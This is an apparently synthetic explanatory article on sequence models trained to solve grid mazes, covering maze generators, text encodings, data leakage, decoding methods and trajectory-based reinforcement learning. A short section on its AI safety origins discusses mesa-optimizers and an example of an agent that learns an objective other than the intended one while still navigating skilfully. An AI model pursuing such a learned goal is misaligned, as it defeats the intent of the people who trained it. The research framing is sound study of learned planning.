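# Sampling rollouts from sequence models trained on grid mazes, and using them to study learned planning

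## Grid mazes, sequence models and the question of planning

A grid maze is a rectangular lattice of cells in which passages connect some neighbouring cells and walls separate others. The task is to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell. Machine learning researchers write such mazes out as text and train sequence models, neural networks that continue a string of symbols, to continue a maze's description with a path that solves it. They then give the trained model mazes that were not in its training data and study the paths it generates. They are mostly interested in what the model does where a passage divides. It might work out where each branch leads and take the right one, or it might continue the way the training paths usually did. Either can produce correct paths, so much of the research looks for ways to determine which one a model is doing.

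### A maze as a graph and as text

Mathematically, a maze is a graph. Its cells are nodes, its passages are edges between neighbouring nodes, and a wall is a missing edge. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes software for this research that represents mazes this way. Many experiments use acyclic mazes, which have no loops, so exactly one non-repeating path joins any two connected cells and each puzzle has a single right answer. A fork is a cell where the path could continue in more than one legal direction.

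The sequence model receives this graph as a row of tokens, the units into which a model's text is divided, rather than as a picture. In the simplest scheme, each cell has its own token, and a few other tokens mark where one part of the text ends and the next begins. A training example lists all the connections in random order, then names the start and the goal, then gives the path cell by cell. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (Ivanitskiy, Spies, Valentine and colleagues, 2023), a forum post that proposed this kind of experiment, includes one full example of a 6 by 6 maze with 35 connections. Its solution passes through 24 cells to get from the start at (0,0) to the goal at (3,2), which would be only five steps away without the walls.

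The usual model is an autoregressive transformer. A transformer passes its tokens through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer every position can draw on information from the positions before it. "Autoregressive" means that the model generates a sequence one token at a time, each conditioned on the prompt and on what it has already written. If *p* is the prompt (connections, start and goal) and *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ are the tokens of a path, the probability that the model assigns to the whole path is a product of single-token probabilities:

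P(*r* | *p*) = P(*r*₁ | *p*) × P(*r*₂ | *p*, *r*₁) × … × P(*r*ₙ | *p*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁)

Training by next-token prediction adjusts the network to maximize the sum of the logarithms of these factors over the training examples. Every factor uses the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on distinguishing it from generation, when the model uses its own earlier tokens and a wrong turn becomes part of the input for everything after it.

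A rollout is a complete output that the model builds from its own successive predictions, here a path through a maze. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) prompt the model with the maze and the two endpoints, take the most probable token at each step, and stop when the model produces the marker that closes the path. This procedure does not block steps through walls. The model learns to avoid them only from its training examples, so a badly trained model can produce a list of cells that do not touch.

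### A fork that separates two explanations

Planning, as the word applies to mazes, means choosing a move by working out, for the maze at hand, where the available branches lead. Pattern completion means choosing a move from regularities of the training paths without working that out. In a corridor the two predict the same move, because there is only one way on. They also agree at any fork where habit happens to match the right answer. They come apart in a maze like this one, with the start at S and the goal at G:

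```
+---+---+---+
|           |
+   +---+   +
| S     | G |
+---+---+---+
```

The only fork is at S. Ignoring walls, the cell to the right is one step from the goal and the cell above is three steps away. The cell to the right is a dead end, but the cell above leads along the top row to the goal, which takes four moves from S. A rule that always moves to the open neighbour nearest the goal, ignoring walls, enters the dead end, while a planner goes up.

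Going up is still weak evidence of planning. The dead end is a single cell, so its token appears only once in the list of connections. A model could avoid it by never moving to a cell that appears once in the list, unless that cell is the goal. This rule requires looking only one cell ahead. The 6 by 6 maze from the forum post has a harder case at (2,1), the fourth cell of the solution. The wrong branch there runs through (3,1) and (4,1) and ends at (4,2). Both (3,1) and (4,2) are next to the goal but separated from it by a wall. The correct branch goes to (2,0) and takes twenty moves to reach the goal. Heading for the goal fails at this fork, and counting appearances in the list doesn't help because (3,1) and (2,0) each appear twice.

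A network could plausibly learn several strategies that fall between blind habit and exhaustive exploration of the maze. They differ in how much they involve working out where branches lead.

The least demanding strategy is to follow corridors and guess at forks. It requires reading the maze's connections, but not knowing what lies beyond a fork. Only four of the 23 moves in the 6 by 6 solution start from a fork, so a corridor-follower that never turns back gets the other 19 right whenever it is on the correct path, and it completes the whole path by luck about one time in sixteen. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposes using this kind of solver to measure how hard a maze is. Adding a preference for moves toward the goal requires knowing where the goal is, but still nothing about the branches. This preference would not help in the 6 by 6 maze, because at three of the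 four forks both neighbours are equally near the goal, and at the fourth, (2,1), it favours the wrong move.

Dead-end filling crosses out every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats until no such cell remains. In a connected maze without cycles, the remaining cells form the solution. Each step uses only a cell and its neighbours, and the procedure never follows a candidate route from one end to the other, but the result shows whether each branch leads to the goal. Calling this habit would be misleading, because it is a computation about the particular maze and counts as planning in the sense above.

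*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that one trained recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, approximates this procedure.

Tracing back from the goal also counts as planning, because it shows which branch at the fork contains the goal, even if it ignores all the others. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a test graph around this possibility. Several separate paths leave the start and one of them ends at the goal, so a solver can either examine every path from the start or walk back from the goal without meeting a fork. In ordinary mazes, the backward walk can meet forks too. In the 6 by 6 example it meets four, the first of them at the goal cell.

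Some researchers set stricter criteria for planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Dead-end filling fits that description badly because it proposes no route to evaluate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) distinguishes a plan, meaning a sequence of future actions, from the search that might have produced it. This distinction matters for mazes too, because a network could represent the whole route before its first move without searching, if the maze resembles one from training.

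### Why mazes suit the question

A computer can solve any of these mazes exactly, usually with a shortest-path algorithm such as A*, so researchers know the right move at every fork before the model makes one. They can also set the difficulty. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026), a paper on a different way of generating text, uses 20 by 20 grids and keeps only mazes whose shortest path contains at least 71 cells. It also checks each answer cell by cell and accepts any shortest path, because a maze with loops can have several. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) varies the size instead, and its test paths average about 26 moves on a 10 by 10 lattice and 51 on a 15 by 15 lattice.

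Changing the generator, the subject of the next section, produces kinds of mazes that were absent from the training data. A heuristic that fit the training paths may fail on them. Few tasks in ordinary language offer this much control. But a small, regular puzzle may reward shortcuts that a richer task would not, and findings about a tiny maze-solving model may not carry over to a large language model.

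### Where the question came from

The concern behind this work came from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what would follow if training produced a network that runs a search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer. Its programmers don't specify its objective directly. Training selects an objective that gives good results, and that objective may differ from the one they intended.

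Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might still head for the doors, or it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. The second outcome is troubling because the agent still navigates well but does not pursue the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues also hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. If they are right, solving any number of mazes cannot by itself establish that a model searches.

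In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) addressed a practical problem, which was that nobody knew what a learned search would look like inside a transformer, or whether one would be there at all. A transformer runs each layer once, in order, which caps the number of consecutive steps behind any one prediction. If a search needs the same subroutine several times, the network must also learn it separately in several places. They acknowledged that transformers might be only "a giant bag of heuristics". They suggested training transformers on tasks that seem to demand search, such as mazes and chess, and looking inside them.

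The limit on consecutive steps affects which strategies a model can use. A model with fewer layers than the path has moves cannot trace the path one cell per layer, as the 2023 post points out, and must handle several steps at once. Dead-end filling would suit such a model because, if all the dead ends shrink simultaneously, it takes only four rounds on the 6 by 6 maze, whose solution is 23 moves long.

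*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* turned the general suggestion into a programme for studying small maze transformers. It describes heuristics as shortcuts learned in training, such as memorized solutions to patterns that recur across mazes, and search as explicitly considering possible future steps when choosing the next one. It places some of its hypotheses on a continuum between the two. The possible outcomes range from memorizing every maze, through relying on heuristics, to learning to search.

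The post's more specific hypotheses are about the network's internals. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, might link each cell to its neighbours. Early layers might discard dead ends, or the model might extend several candidate paths in parallel. The most telling hypothesis, called precognition, is that a model that reliably turns the right way should have some representation of the path ahead when it reaches a fork, because in an acyclic maze a wrong turn rules out success unless the path doubles back. The motivation is the one Hubinger and colleagues gave. In a reply to a reader, the team imagined a model that had learned to go to the top right corner because the path happened to end there during training.

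Whether "search" is the right thing to look for is disputed. In a later project proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the maze group said it believed that solving mazes robustly requires some kind of internal search. Whether that is true depends on how broadly "search" is defined, since dead-end filling solves every acyclic maze without comparing candidate routes. *searching for searching for search*, a forum post from February 2024, goes further and calls the whole direction "conceptually fraught", perhaps too much so to be worth pursuing. This objection is weaker against the narrower question of whether a model works out where the branches lead, because that question has a fairly definite meaning at any given fork.

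### Paths, written traces and activations

The easiest evidence to collect is the paths that rollouts take. Researchers can measure how often rollouts take the correct branch, and whether that rate drops when dead ends are longer or the mazes are of a different kind. A model that relies on habits specific to its training mazes should do worse after such changes. But a model that scores well could always be using a cleverer heuristic that nobody has thought to rule out.

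Some models write a search trace, a record of a search algorithm's steps, before they give the final path. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning explicit when the representations of the plan are in the model's output, and implicit when they are in its hidden activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction. An explicit trace is easy to check step by step, but the final path may not depend on it.

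To study implicit planning, researchers have to examine the model's activations. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can test whether they contain information about a wall or a cell further along the path. NicholasKees and janus warn that a successful probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property being tested, and that the network may not use it. Researchers can address this with an intervention, in which they change the activations and observe the output. In the small maze above, they could suppress the supposed representation of the route through the top row and see whether the model now turns right, into the dead end.

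## Generating mazes and turning them into tokens

A program generates the mazes for these experiments, often hundreds of thousands at a time. The generation algorithm determines how many loops, long corridors and forks the training paths contain, and therefore which shortcuts will work for a model. Many groups use the Python library *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025), which offers several generators, filters for the finished mazes, and tools for converting them to text.

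### Mazes without loops

Three common generators each produce a spanning tree, a set of passages that joins all the cells without forming a loop. On an *n* by *n* grid, every spanning tree has *n*² − 1 passages. The generators differ in which tree shapes they produce most often.

Randomized depth-first search starts at one cell, opens a passage to a random unvisited neighbour and moves there. When it gets stuck, it backs up along its path to the latest cell that still has an unvisited neighbour, continuing until it has visited every cell. Because it branches only after getting stuck, it makes long corridors and few forks. A model can therefore predict most of a training path correctly by following corridors, so these mazes favour that strategy.

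Kruskal's algorithm puts all possible connections in random order and opens each one only if no route yet joins its two cells. Passages grow all over the grid at once. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) compares several generators and describes Kruskal mazes as biased towards short local connections and dead ends. A model can rule out a short dead end by looking a cell or two past the fork, so counting forks overstates how much foresight these mazes require. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), a paper on visual reasoning, chose Kruskal's algorithm after weighing generation speed, path length and branching.

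Wilson's algorithm begins with a single cell as the maze. It takes a random walk from an unvisited cell, erasing any loops, until the walk reaches the maze. It then adds the remaining path to the maze and repeats. This makes every spanning tree equally likely, so there is no extra preference for corridors or stubs that a model could exploit. However, the algorithm is slow, averaging 677 milliseconds per maze in the library's benchmarks, compared with 28 for depth-first search and 13 for Kruskal's algorithm.

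Dead-end filling solves the mazes from all three. The choice of endpoints can add another shortcut. Knutson and colleagues tested a recurrent network trained on mazes whose start always had exactly one neighbour, so the first move was never a choice. When they allowed starts with several neighbours, its accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved those mazes too.

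The library can also make "forkless" mazes. According to the source code in understanding-search's *docs for maze-dataset v1.3.2*, this option runs depth-first search without backtracking, which leaves one winding corridor. The model has to choose between two directions if the start is inside the corridor, but has only one option if the start is at an end. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that everything after the first step is path-following, apart from recognizing the goal. A model that guesses the first move and then follows the corridor will solve at least half of these mazes on average, however long the path is. A high score therefore shows that the model can read connections and stay between walls, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a fork halfway along a route.

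### Loops and open space

Percolation opens each possible connection independently with a fixed probability *p*. Low values break the grid into disconnected pieces, so the start and goal must be in the same piece. High values produce many loops. At *p* = 1 there are no walls, so a model that always moves towards the goal will reach it. Corridors are short except at low values of *p*, and at many forks both branches lead to the goal, so a careless choice does little harm.

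A common compromise is to run depth-first search and then percolate. A 6 by 6 lattice has 60 possible connections, of which the tree uses 35. With *p* = 0.1, the setting that Ivanitskiy and colleagues used, percolation opens an average of 2.5 of the other 25, and each one adds a loop. About 7% of these mazes gain no connection and stay acyclic, so a test set of "mazes with loops" includes some that have none. Dead-end filling is no longer enough when a maze has loops, because a loop has no dead end to start from and so stays open.

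The drunkard's walk starts with a grid of solid wall and digs out every cell that a random walk enters, until it has cleared a set fraction of the grid. All the open cells are connected because a single walk dug them. The result looks like a cave, with open chambers and looping corridors. Most steps towards the goal inside a chamber are safe, so heading for the goal works more often than in a tree-structured maze.

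Mazes can also be made by placing walls at random. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, which introduced the Searchformer model, turned a random 30 to 50% of cells into walls, picked a start and a goal, and ran A\*. They kept a maze only if it had a solution at least as long as the side of the grid. These mazes have loops and patches of open space, so their forks often rejoin. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, found that their solutions are shorter than those of depth-first mazes of the same nominal size. Here too, a model may learn the shortcut of heading for the goal. The length filter removes the most trivial cases but does not prevent this, since a path can be long just because the endpoints are far apart.

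Mazes with loops can also have more than one shortest path. In an open block of 4 by 4 cells, there are 20 equally short paths from one corner to the opposite one. Comparing a rollout with a single stored solution marks the other 19 wrong, so on mazes with loops the score is only a lower bound on how often the model finds a shortest path. Lehnert and colleagues built two versions of their data to deal with this. In one, A* always breaks ties the same way, which gives each maze a unique reference path, but the model then has to learn the tie-breaking rule as well as the task. In the other, A* breaks ties at random, so the training data contain various shortest paths.

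### One maze, two encodings

The maze below has eight connections. Its solution has one fork, at the cell to the right of S. The wrong branch runs down the right-hand side and ends next to the goal, separated from it by a wall.

```
+---+---+---+
| S         |
+---+   +   +
|       |   |
+   +---+   +
|     G |   |
+---+---+---+
```

In the maze-dataset format, each cell's token gives its row and column, counted from the top left, and a connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, the other cell and a separator. Leaving out the markers that open and close each part, the training example reads:

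```
(1,1) ↔ (0,1) ;  (2,0) ↔ (2,1) ;  (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ;  (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ;
(1,0) ↔ (2,0) ;  (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ;  (0,1) ↔ (0,2) ;  (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ;
start  (0,0)
goal   (2,1)
path   (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1)
```

Shuffling the list of connections matters because depth-first search carves long corridors one connection after another. In that order, whole stretches of the solution would appear as consecutive entries in the list, and a model could copy them.

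The Searchformer format lists walls instead, and a wall there fills a whole cell. To write the same maze this way, one has to spread it over a 5 by 5 grid, with extra rows and columns to hold the walls and passages. Valmeekam and colleagues do the equivalent when they place 15 by 15 lattice mazes in 30 by 30 grids. Each cell then takes separate tokens for *x* and *y*, again counted here from the top left:

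```
S . . . .      start 0 0   goal 2 4
# # . # .      wall 0 1   wall 1 1   wall 3 1   wall 3 2
. . . # .      wall 1 3   wall 2 3   wall 3 3   wall 3 4
. # # # .      plan 0 0   plan 1 0   plan 2 0   plan 2 1
. . G # .      plan 2 2   plan 1 2   plan 0 2   plan 0 3
               plan 0 4   plan 1 4   plan 2 4
```

The maze description is slightly shorter, at 24 tokens against 32, but the answer grows from 6 tokens to 33. (Searchformer's training examples can also carry a search trace before the plan.)

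The model has to do different work with each format. With a connection list, it can find a cell's open neighbours by finding the cell's token in the list and reading the token on the other side of the connector. The tokens don't indicate that (0,1) and (0,2) are close together, so the model has to learn the geometry from training, if it learns it at all. With a wall list, the coordinates give some of the geometry, because all the cells in a column share a token. But the list includes only walls, so to find open neighbours the model has to work out which cells are adjacent and then check which of them are not on the list.

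Other formats fall in between. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the grid row by row with one token per cell, and its model answers with moves such as "right" and "down". A rollout made of moves cannot jump between distant cells, as a list of coordinates can, but the model has to keep track of its position. *AlphaMaze* (2025) gives each cell a coordinate token followed by a token for the pattern of walls around it. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) adds learned row and column information to every token, so the model does not have to infer the layout from the text. The maze-dataset library alone has 19 text-format settings, which combine into more than 5.8 million formats, so two studies that use the same mazes may test quite different reading problems.

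### Maze size and prompt length

A 6 by 6 acyclic maze has 36 cells and so 35 connections. Each connection takes four tokens, so the connection list is 140 tokens long. The endpoints and the markers around the parts of the prompt add eight more. Every spanning tree on the lattice has the same number of connections, so the list is the same length however hard the maze is to solve. For an *n* by *n* maze, the list has 4(*n*² − 1) tokens. In the wall format, the same maze needs 2(*n* − 1)² wall cells at three tokens each.

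| Acyclic maze | Connections | Tokens in connection list | Wall cells | Tokens in wall list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 6 by 6 | 35 | 140 | 50 | 150 |
| 7 by 7 | 48 | 192 | 72 | 216 |
| 10 by 10 | 99 | 396 | 162 | 486 |
| 20 by 20 | 399 | 1,596 | 722 | 2,166 |

A model trained only on full 6 by 6 mazes has had no training on lists of 192 tokens. If it fails on 7 by 7 mazes, the cause may be the longer routes or the text positions that did not occur in training. Unusually short prompts may also cause errors. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why one of their models did slightly worse on 6 by 6 mazes than on larger ones. Adding loops also changes the length of the list, by about ten tokens on average in the 6 by 6 example with *p* = 0.1.

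One of the library's settings limits how many cells depth-first search may open. With 36 cells open on a 7 by 7 lattice, the maze has 35 connections and 140 tokens, the same as a full 6 by 6 maze, but covers a larger area. Comparing this maze with a full 7 by 7 one shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes with the longer list and denser maze, and how much with the larger lattice alone.

### Keeping test mazes separate from training mazes

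Test mazes that also occur in the training set can inflate the measured accuracy on new mazes. If they make up a share *d* of the test set and the model has memorized them, a true accuracy of *a* on new mazes appears as *a* + *d*(1 − *a*). *DART* (2026), a paper on recurrent networks that learn algorithms, reports that fewer than 0.5% of the mazes in a public depth-first dataset are duplicates, and ignores them. This seems reasonable, since at this rate of overlap a true accuracy of 80% would appear as 80.1% at most.

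For very small mazes, the training and test sets can overlap almost completely. A 3 by 3 lattice has only 192 spanning trees, which give 13,824 puzzles once every choice of start and goal is included. A training set of 100,000 puzzles drawn uniformly at random from these would contain about 99.9% of them, so a lookup table would pass the test. A 5 by 5 lattice has more than 557 million spanning trees, so chance repeats are rare, though a generator biased towards certain shapes will produce more repeats than Wilson's algorithm. Lehnert and colleagues reject duplicates. If the connection list is shuffled, the check has to compare mazes rather than prompts, because listing the same connections in a different order changes the prompt.

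A test example can also have the same walls as a training example but a different start and goal. In an acyclic maze, two routes between the same regions share most of their cells, so a model that has memorized one can reuse it for the other. *Planning with Transformers* avoids this by placing each maze in only the training set or the test set. It trains on 120 mazes, with 100 start and goal pairs for each, and tests on 45 others. Splitting the individual examples at random would have put nearly every maze in both sets, so the score would partly measure how well the model had memorized the walls.

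The effect of rotated and reflected copies is harder to judge. A square maze has up to eight versions, or sixteen puzzles if start and goal can also swap, and a check for identical mazes catches only one of them. With one token per cell, a rotated maze has the same structure as the original but almost none of the same text, so memorizing one helps with the other only if the model has learned the symmetry. The leak is much worse if researchers add rotated copies to their dataset before splitting it, because most test mazes then have a rotated copy in the training set. Generating all the versions of each maze and keeping them together in either the training set or the test set removes the problem.

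Cells that never appear in training cause the opposite error, exaggerating the model's failure to generalize. If each cell has its own token, the model has learned nothing about the tokens for unseen cells, so its failures there are not evidence about its planning. Using separate *x* and *y* tokens reduces this risk, because a new cell can combine two familiar numbers. A milder version of the problem occurs when the cells are familiar but their arrangement is not. The stronger of the two models that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied had trained on mazes that were dense only within 6 by 6 areas, and it did relatively poorly on full 7 by 7 mazes.

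Training and test sets also need matching path lengths. A model that chooses correctly at 90% of forks, independently each time, completes about 66% of paths with four forks but only 43% of paths with eight. If the test paths are shorter than the training paths, the score rises even though the model chooses no better at each fork. Endpoints picked at random include many pairs that are almost adjacent. Lehnert and colleagues matched the lengths of their training and test sequences. In one experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues balanced the training set across five bands of A* search length and kept separate test sets for easier and harder mazes, so they could detect a loss on long problems even if the model improved on short ones.

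## Sampling a path from a trained model

A trained model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure turns those probabilities into a path. The simplest procedure always takes the most probable token:

```
tokens = maze connections + start + goal + path-opening marker
path   = empty list
repeat:
    probabilities = model(tokens)
    next = the token with the highest probability
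    if next is the end-of-path marker:   stop (finished)
    append next to tokens and to path
    if path has reached the length limit:   stop (cut off)
```

Ivanitskiy and colleagues ran this greedy procedure once per maze. Their prompt ended just before the path-opening marker, so the model had to produce the marker itself, which it did every time. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) put the marker in the prompt and otherwise sampled the same way. The better of its two models solved 96.6% of its mazes.

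Nothing in this loop prevents the model from stepping through a wall, and some models often do. One model that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied was trained only on mazes without forks. On 6 by 6 mazes with forks, 94.5% of its rollouts ended at the goal, but only 37.5% avoided crossing walls.

### Greedy choice, random sampling and temperature

Suppose a model reaches a fork in an acyclic maze and gives the left branch a probability of 0.6 and the right branch 0.4. Greedy decoding goes left every time, just as it would if the model had given left 0.99. If right is correct, the model fails every time, as it would if it had given that branch no probability. Random sampling draws the next token according to the probabilities, so about 60 rollouts in 100 go left and 40 go right. Sampling therefore shows the split, but estimating it takes many rollouts.

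A model that plans by reliably computing where both branches lead should put nearly all the probability on one of them. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 looks more like the result of a weak regularity in the training paths, although an unreliable computation could also produce it. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from the model's output at the fork, without sampling. In a maze with loops, an even split may be correct. If both branches begin shortest paths and the training data broke ties at random, as in one of Lehnert and colleagues' datasets, training rewards the model for dividing its probability between them.

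The two procedures can differ greatly over a whole path. If a path has four two-way forks and the model assigns probability 0.6 to the correct branch at each, greedy decoding always solves the maze, whereas random sampling solves it only 13% of the time. If the model instead assigns 0.6 to the wrong branch at one of the forks, greedy decoding never solves the maze, but random sampling still does 9% of the time. Greedy scores therefore exaggerate small differences between models when the probabilities are close to even.

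A temperature setting *T* adjusts how random the sampling is. It replaces each probability *p*ᵢ with

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At *T* = 0.5 the fork's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, and at *T* = 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. As *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice.

High temperatures also make illegal moves more likely. Suppose a model gives probability 0.99 to the correct cell at every step and 0.01 to one cell behind a wall. On a path of 23 moves, greedy decoding never crosses a wall, but 21% of rollouts sampled at *T* = 1 cross at least one. At *T* = 2, the illegal move's probability rises to 0.09, and 89% of rollouts contain at least one illegal move. A high rate of illegal moves is therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is known.

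When several rollouts are drawn for each maze, one can report the average success rate or count a maze as solved if any rollout is correct. The average measures how often the model takes the correct path. The second method, which Lehnert and colleagues use with 64 samples, measures only whether the correct path is among those the model produces fairly often. If one rollout succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *k* independent rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. At the fork above, if the right-hand branch is correct, at least one of ten samples takes it 99.4% of the time, even though the model prefers the other branch.

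### Length limits and malformed output

Some rollouts never produce the end-of-path marker, so the procedure needs a length limit. On a 6 by 6 lattice, a path that never repeats a cell has at most 36 cells, so with one token per cell, a limit of 37 leaves room for any such path and the end marker. In the longer Searchformer format, the same path can take 213 tokens. A limit that is too low cuts off long solutions and makes the model seem to plan badly over long distances. It also cuts off rollouts that enter a dead end and walk back out, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues count as valid if they cross no walls.

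Other rollouts finish but are not paths. They may contain a stray marker, half a coordinate or two consecutive cells that do not touch. It is safest to keep these rollouts and count them as failures. If 60% of rollouts are correct and 20% are malformed, discarding the malformed ones raises the reported accuracy to 75%. Repairing them by deleting a stray cell or closing a gap can produce a path that the model did not write. Recording cut-off and malformed rollouts separately is still useful, because it helps distinguish a model that has not learned the format from one that writes a well-formed path into a dead end.

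### Blocking illegal moves

A program can check the maze at every step, set the probability of each illegal move to zero and rescale the rest. This form of constrained decoding guarantees that no rollout crosses a wall, but the rollouts then no longer show whether the model has learned where the walls are.

Suppose the network assigns probability 0.5 to a cell behind a wall, 0.3 to the left branch and 0.2 to the right. After the program blocks the illegal move and rescales the rest, the left and right branches have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The rollout then looks like one from a model that is mildly biased toward the left branch, although the network assigned the highest probability to moving through the wall.

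If constrained decoding also forbids turning back, each corridor cell has only one permitted move, so even an untrained network would do about as well as the corridor-follower from the first section, which guesses only at forks. Constrained decoding is reasonable for studying choices at forks separately from knowledge of the walls, but researchers should then also report how much probability the constraint removed, or how the same model does without it.

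### Search outside the model

Beam search keeps several partial paths at once. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token, then keeps the *B* sequences with the highest total probability, where *B* is the beam width. Greedy decoding is beam search with *B* = 1.

Suppose that the right-hand branch is correct at the fork where the model gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. After a left turn, the model gives its most likely next cell a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.9 after a right turn. The two-step paths then have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A beam search of width two keeps both branches after the first step and ranks the correct path first after the second.

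The network still assigns a higher probability to the wrong branch at the fork. The search corrected the mistake by following both branches further and comparing the results, which is close to what this report means by planning. The network only had to respond differently once inside the wrong branch. Success with a wide beam is therefore evidence about the network and the search together, and comparing it with greedy decoding gives some idea of what the search contributed.

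Beam search can also make the output worse. It favours short paths, because each extra move multiplies the path's probability by a number that is at most 1. If a model assigns 0.9 to the correct cell at each of 23 moves, the whole path has a probability of about 0.09. If the model also assigns 0.1 to a first move straight through the walls to the goal, and then ends the path with near certainty, that illegal path is more probable than the correct one. Greedy decoding would never take it, but a beam search that keeps finished paths can return it.

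A simpler external search generates many complete paths and returns one that passes a check against the maze. With fifty independent attempts, the corridor-follower would solve the 6 by 6 maze from the first section 96% of the time. The combined system finds a correct path by trying branches, although its generator never computes where any of them lead. The individual attempts are more informative about the model than the path the checker selects.

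### Open-loop and closed-loop rollouts

The rollouts described so far are open-loop, meaning the model generates the whole path without feedback. In a closed-loop rollout, an environment carries out each move and returns the true position before the model generates the next move. If a move would run into a wall, the environment typically leaves the position unchanged.

A closed-loop environment returns the position the model's own move led to, which may be a dead end. Teacher forcing instead puts the model back on the correct path after a mistake.

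When a model is given the full maze and writes its path as cells, the position returned in a closed-loop rollout adds no information after a legal move, because the model has just written that cell. Open-loop and closed-loop rollouts therefore differ only once the model attempts an illegal move. The difference is larger when the model writes directions, because one mistake in an open-loop rollout can make every later move wrong.

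Closed-loop success rates therefore don't reveal attempts to cross walls, much as with constrained decoding, unless researchers count the collisions. The rates also depend heavily on how many moves the model may make. Even a random walk eventually reaches the goal of a connected maze, so the length of the route matters as much as whether it reaches the goal. *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026), a paper on robot planning, limits the time for executing a plan in one of its maze tests for a related reason. With unlimited time, the robot's controller could reach the goal by heading directly for it, however bad the plan.

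### Models trained on recorded trajectories

Closed-loop sampling is standard in offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent only on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. Two papers from 2021 treat this problem as sequence modelling but sample from their models in different ways.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) represents each recorded trajectory as a repeating triple of return-to-go (the sum of rewards from that point to the end), state and action. During training, the model learns which actions followed each combination of state and eventual return. To use the model, the researchers specify a desired return, such as 1 for success, and the model predicts an action. The environment carries out the action and produces the new state and any reward. The program then subtracts that reward from the desired return before the next prediction.

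Their graph experiment is the closest to a maze. It used one random graph of 20 nodes, 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, and a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, so the highest possible return from a node corresponds to the shortest path. Requesting that return would require knowing the path's length in advance, so the researchers had the model generate the return as well and multiplied its probabilities by the tenth power of a preference for short paths. With walks of at most ten steps, this gives a three-step path about 110 times the weight of a six-step path.

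The generated paths were close to the shortest possible, although the training walks were random. This is weaker evidence of planning than it may appear, because only 15.8% of the generated paths combined pieces of different walks. The rest already existed as segments of the training data. The graph was also the same in training and testing, so the model could store its connections in its weights, whereas a maze model has to read the connections from a new prompt.

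In a second experiment, an agent had to pick up a key in one room of a grid, pass through an empty room and reach a door in a third. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random actions. Imitating only the successful trajectories gave 95.1%, so conditioning on a high return seems to have worked here mainly by selecting those trajectories from the training data.

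*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions, so it can generate a possible future before the agent moves. A beam search with a default width of 256 and a horizon of 15 steps looks for a good continuation. The agent carries out the first action, observes the true state and searches again.

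The search can rank futures by probability or by predicted reward. To reach a particular goal, the researchers put the desired final state at the beginning of the sequence, so that every later prediction can use it. Maze prompts that place the goal before the path work the same way. On grid maps of rooms and doors that were not in the training data, this method reached 94% of the test goals. The maps changed between episodes, so memorizing a single layout would not have been enough. The 94% figure measures the network, the beam search and the closed loop together, and the paper gives no result for the network alone.

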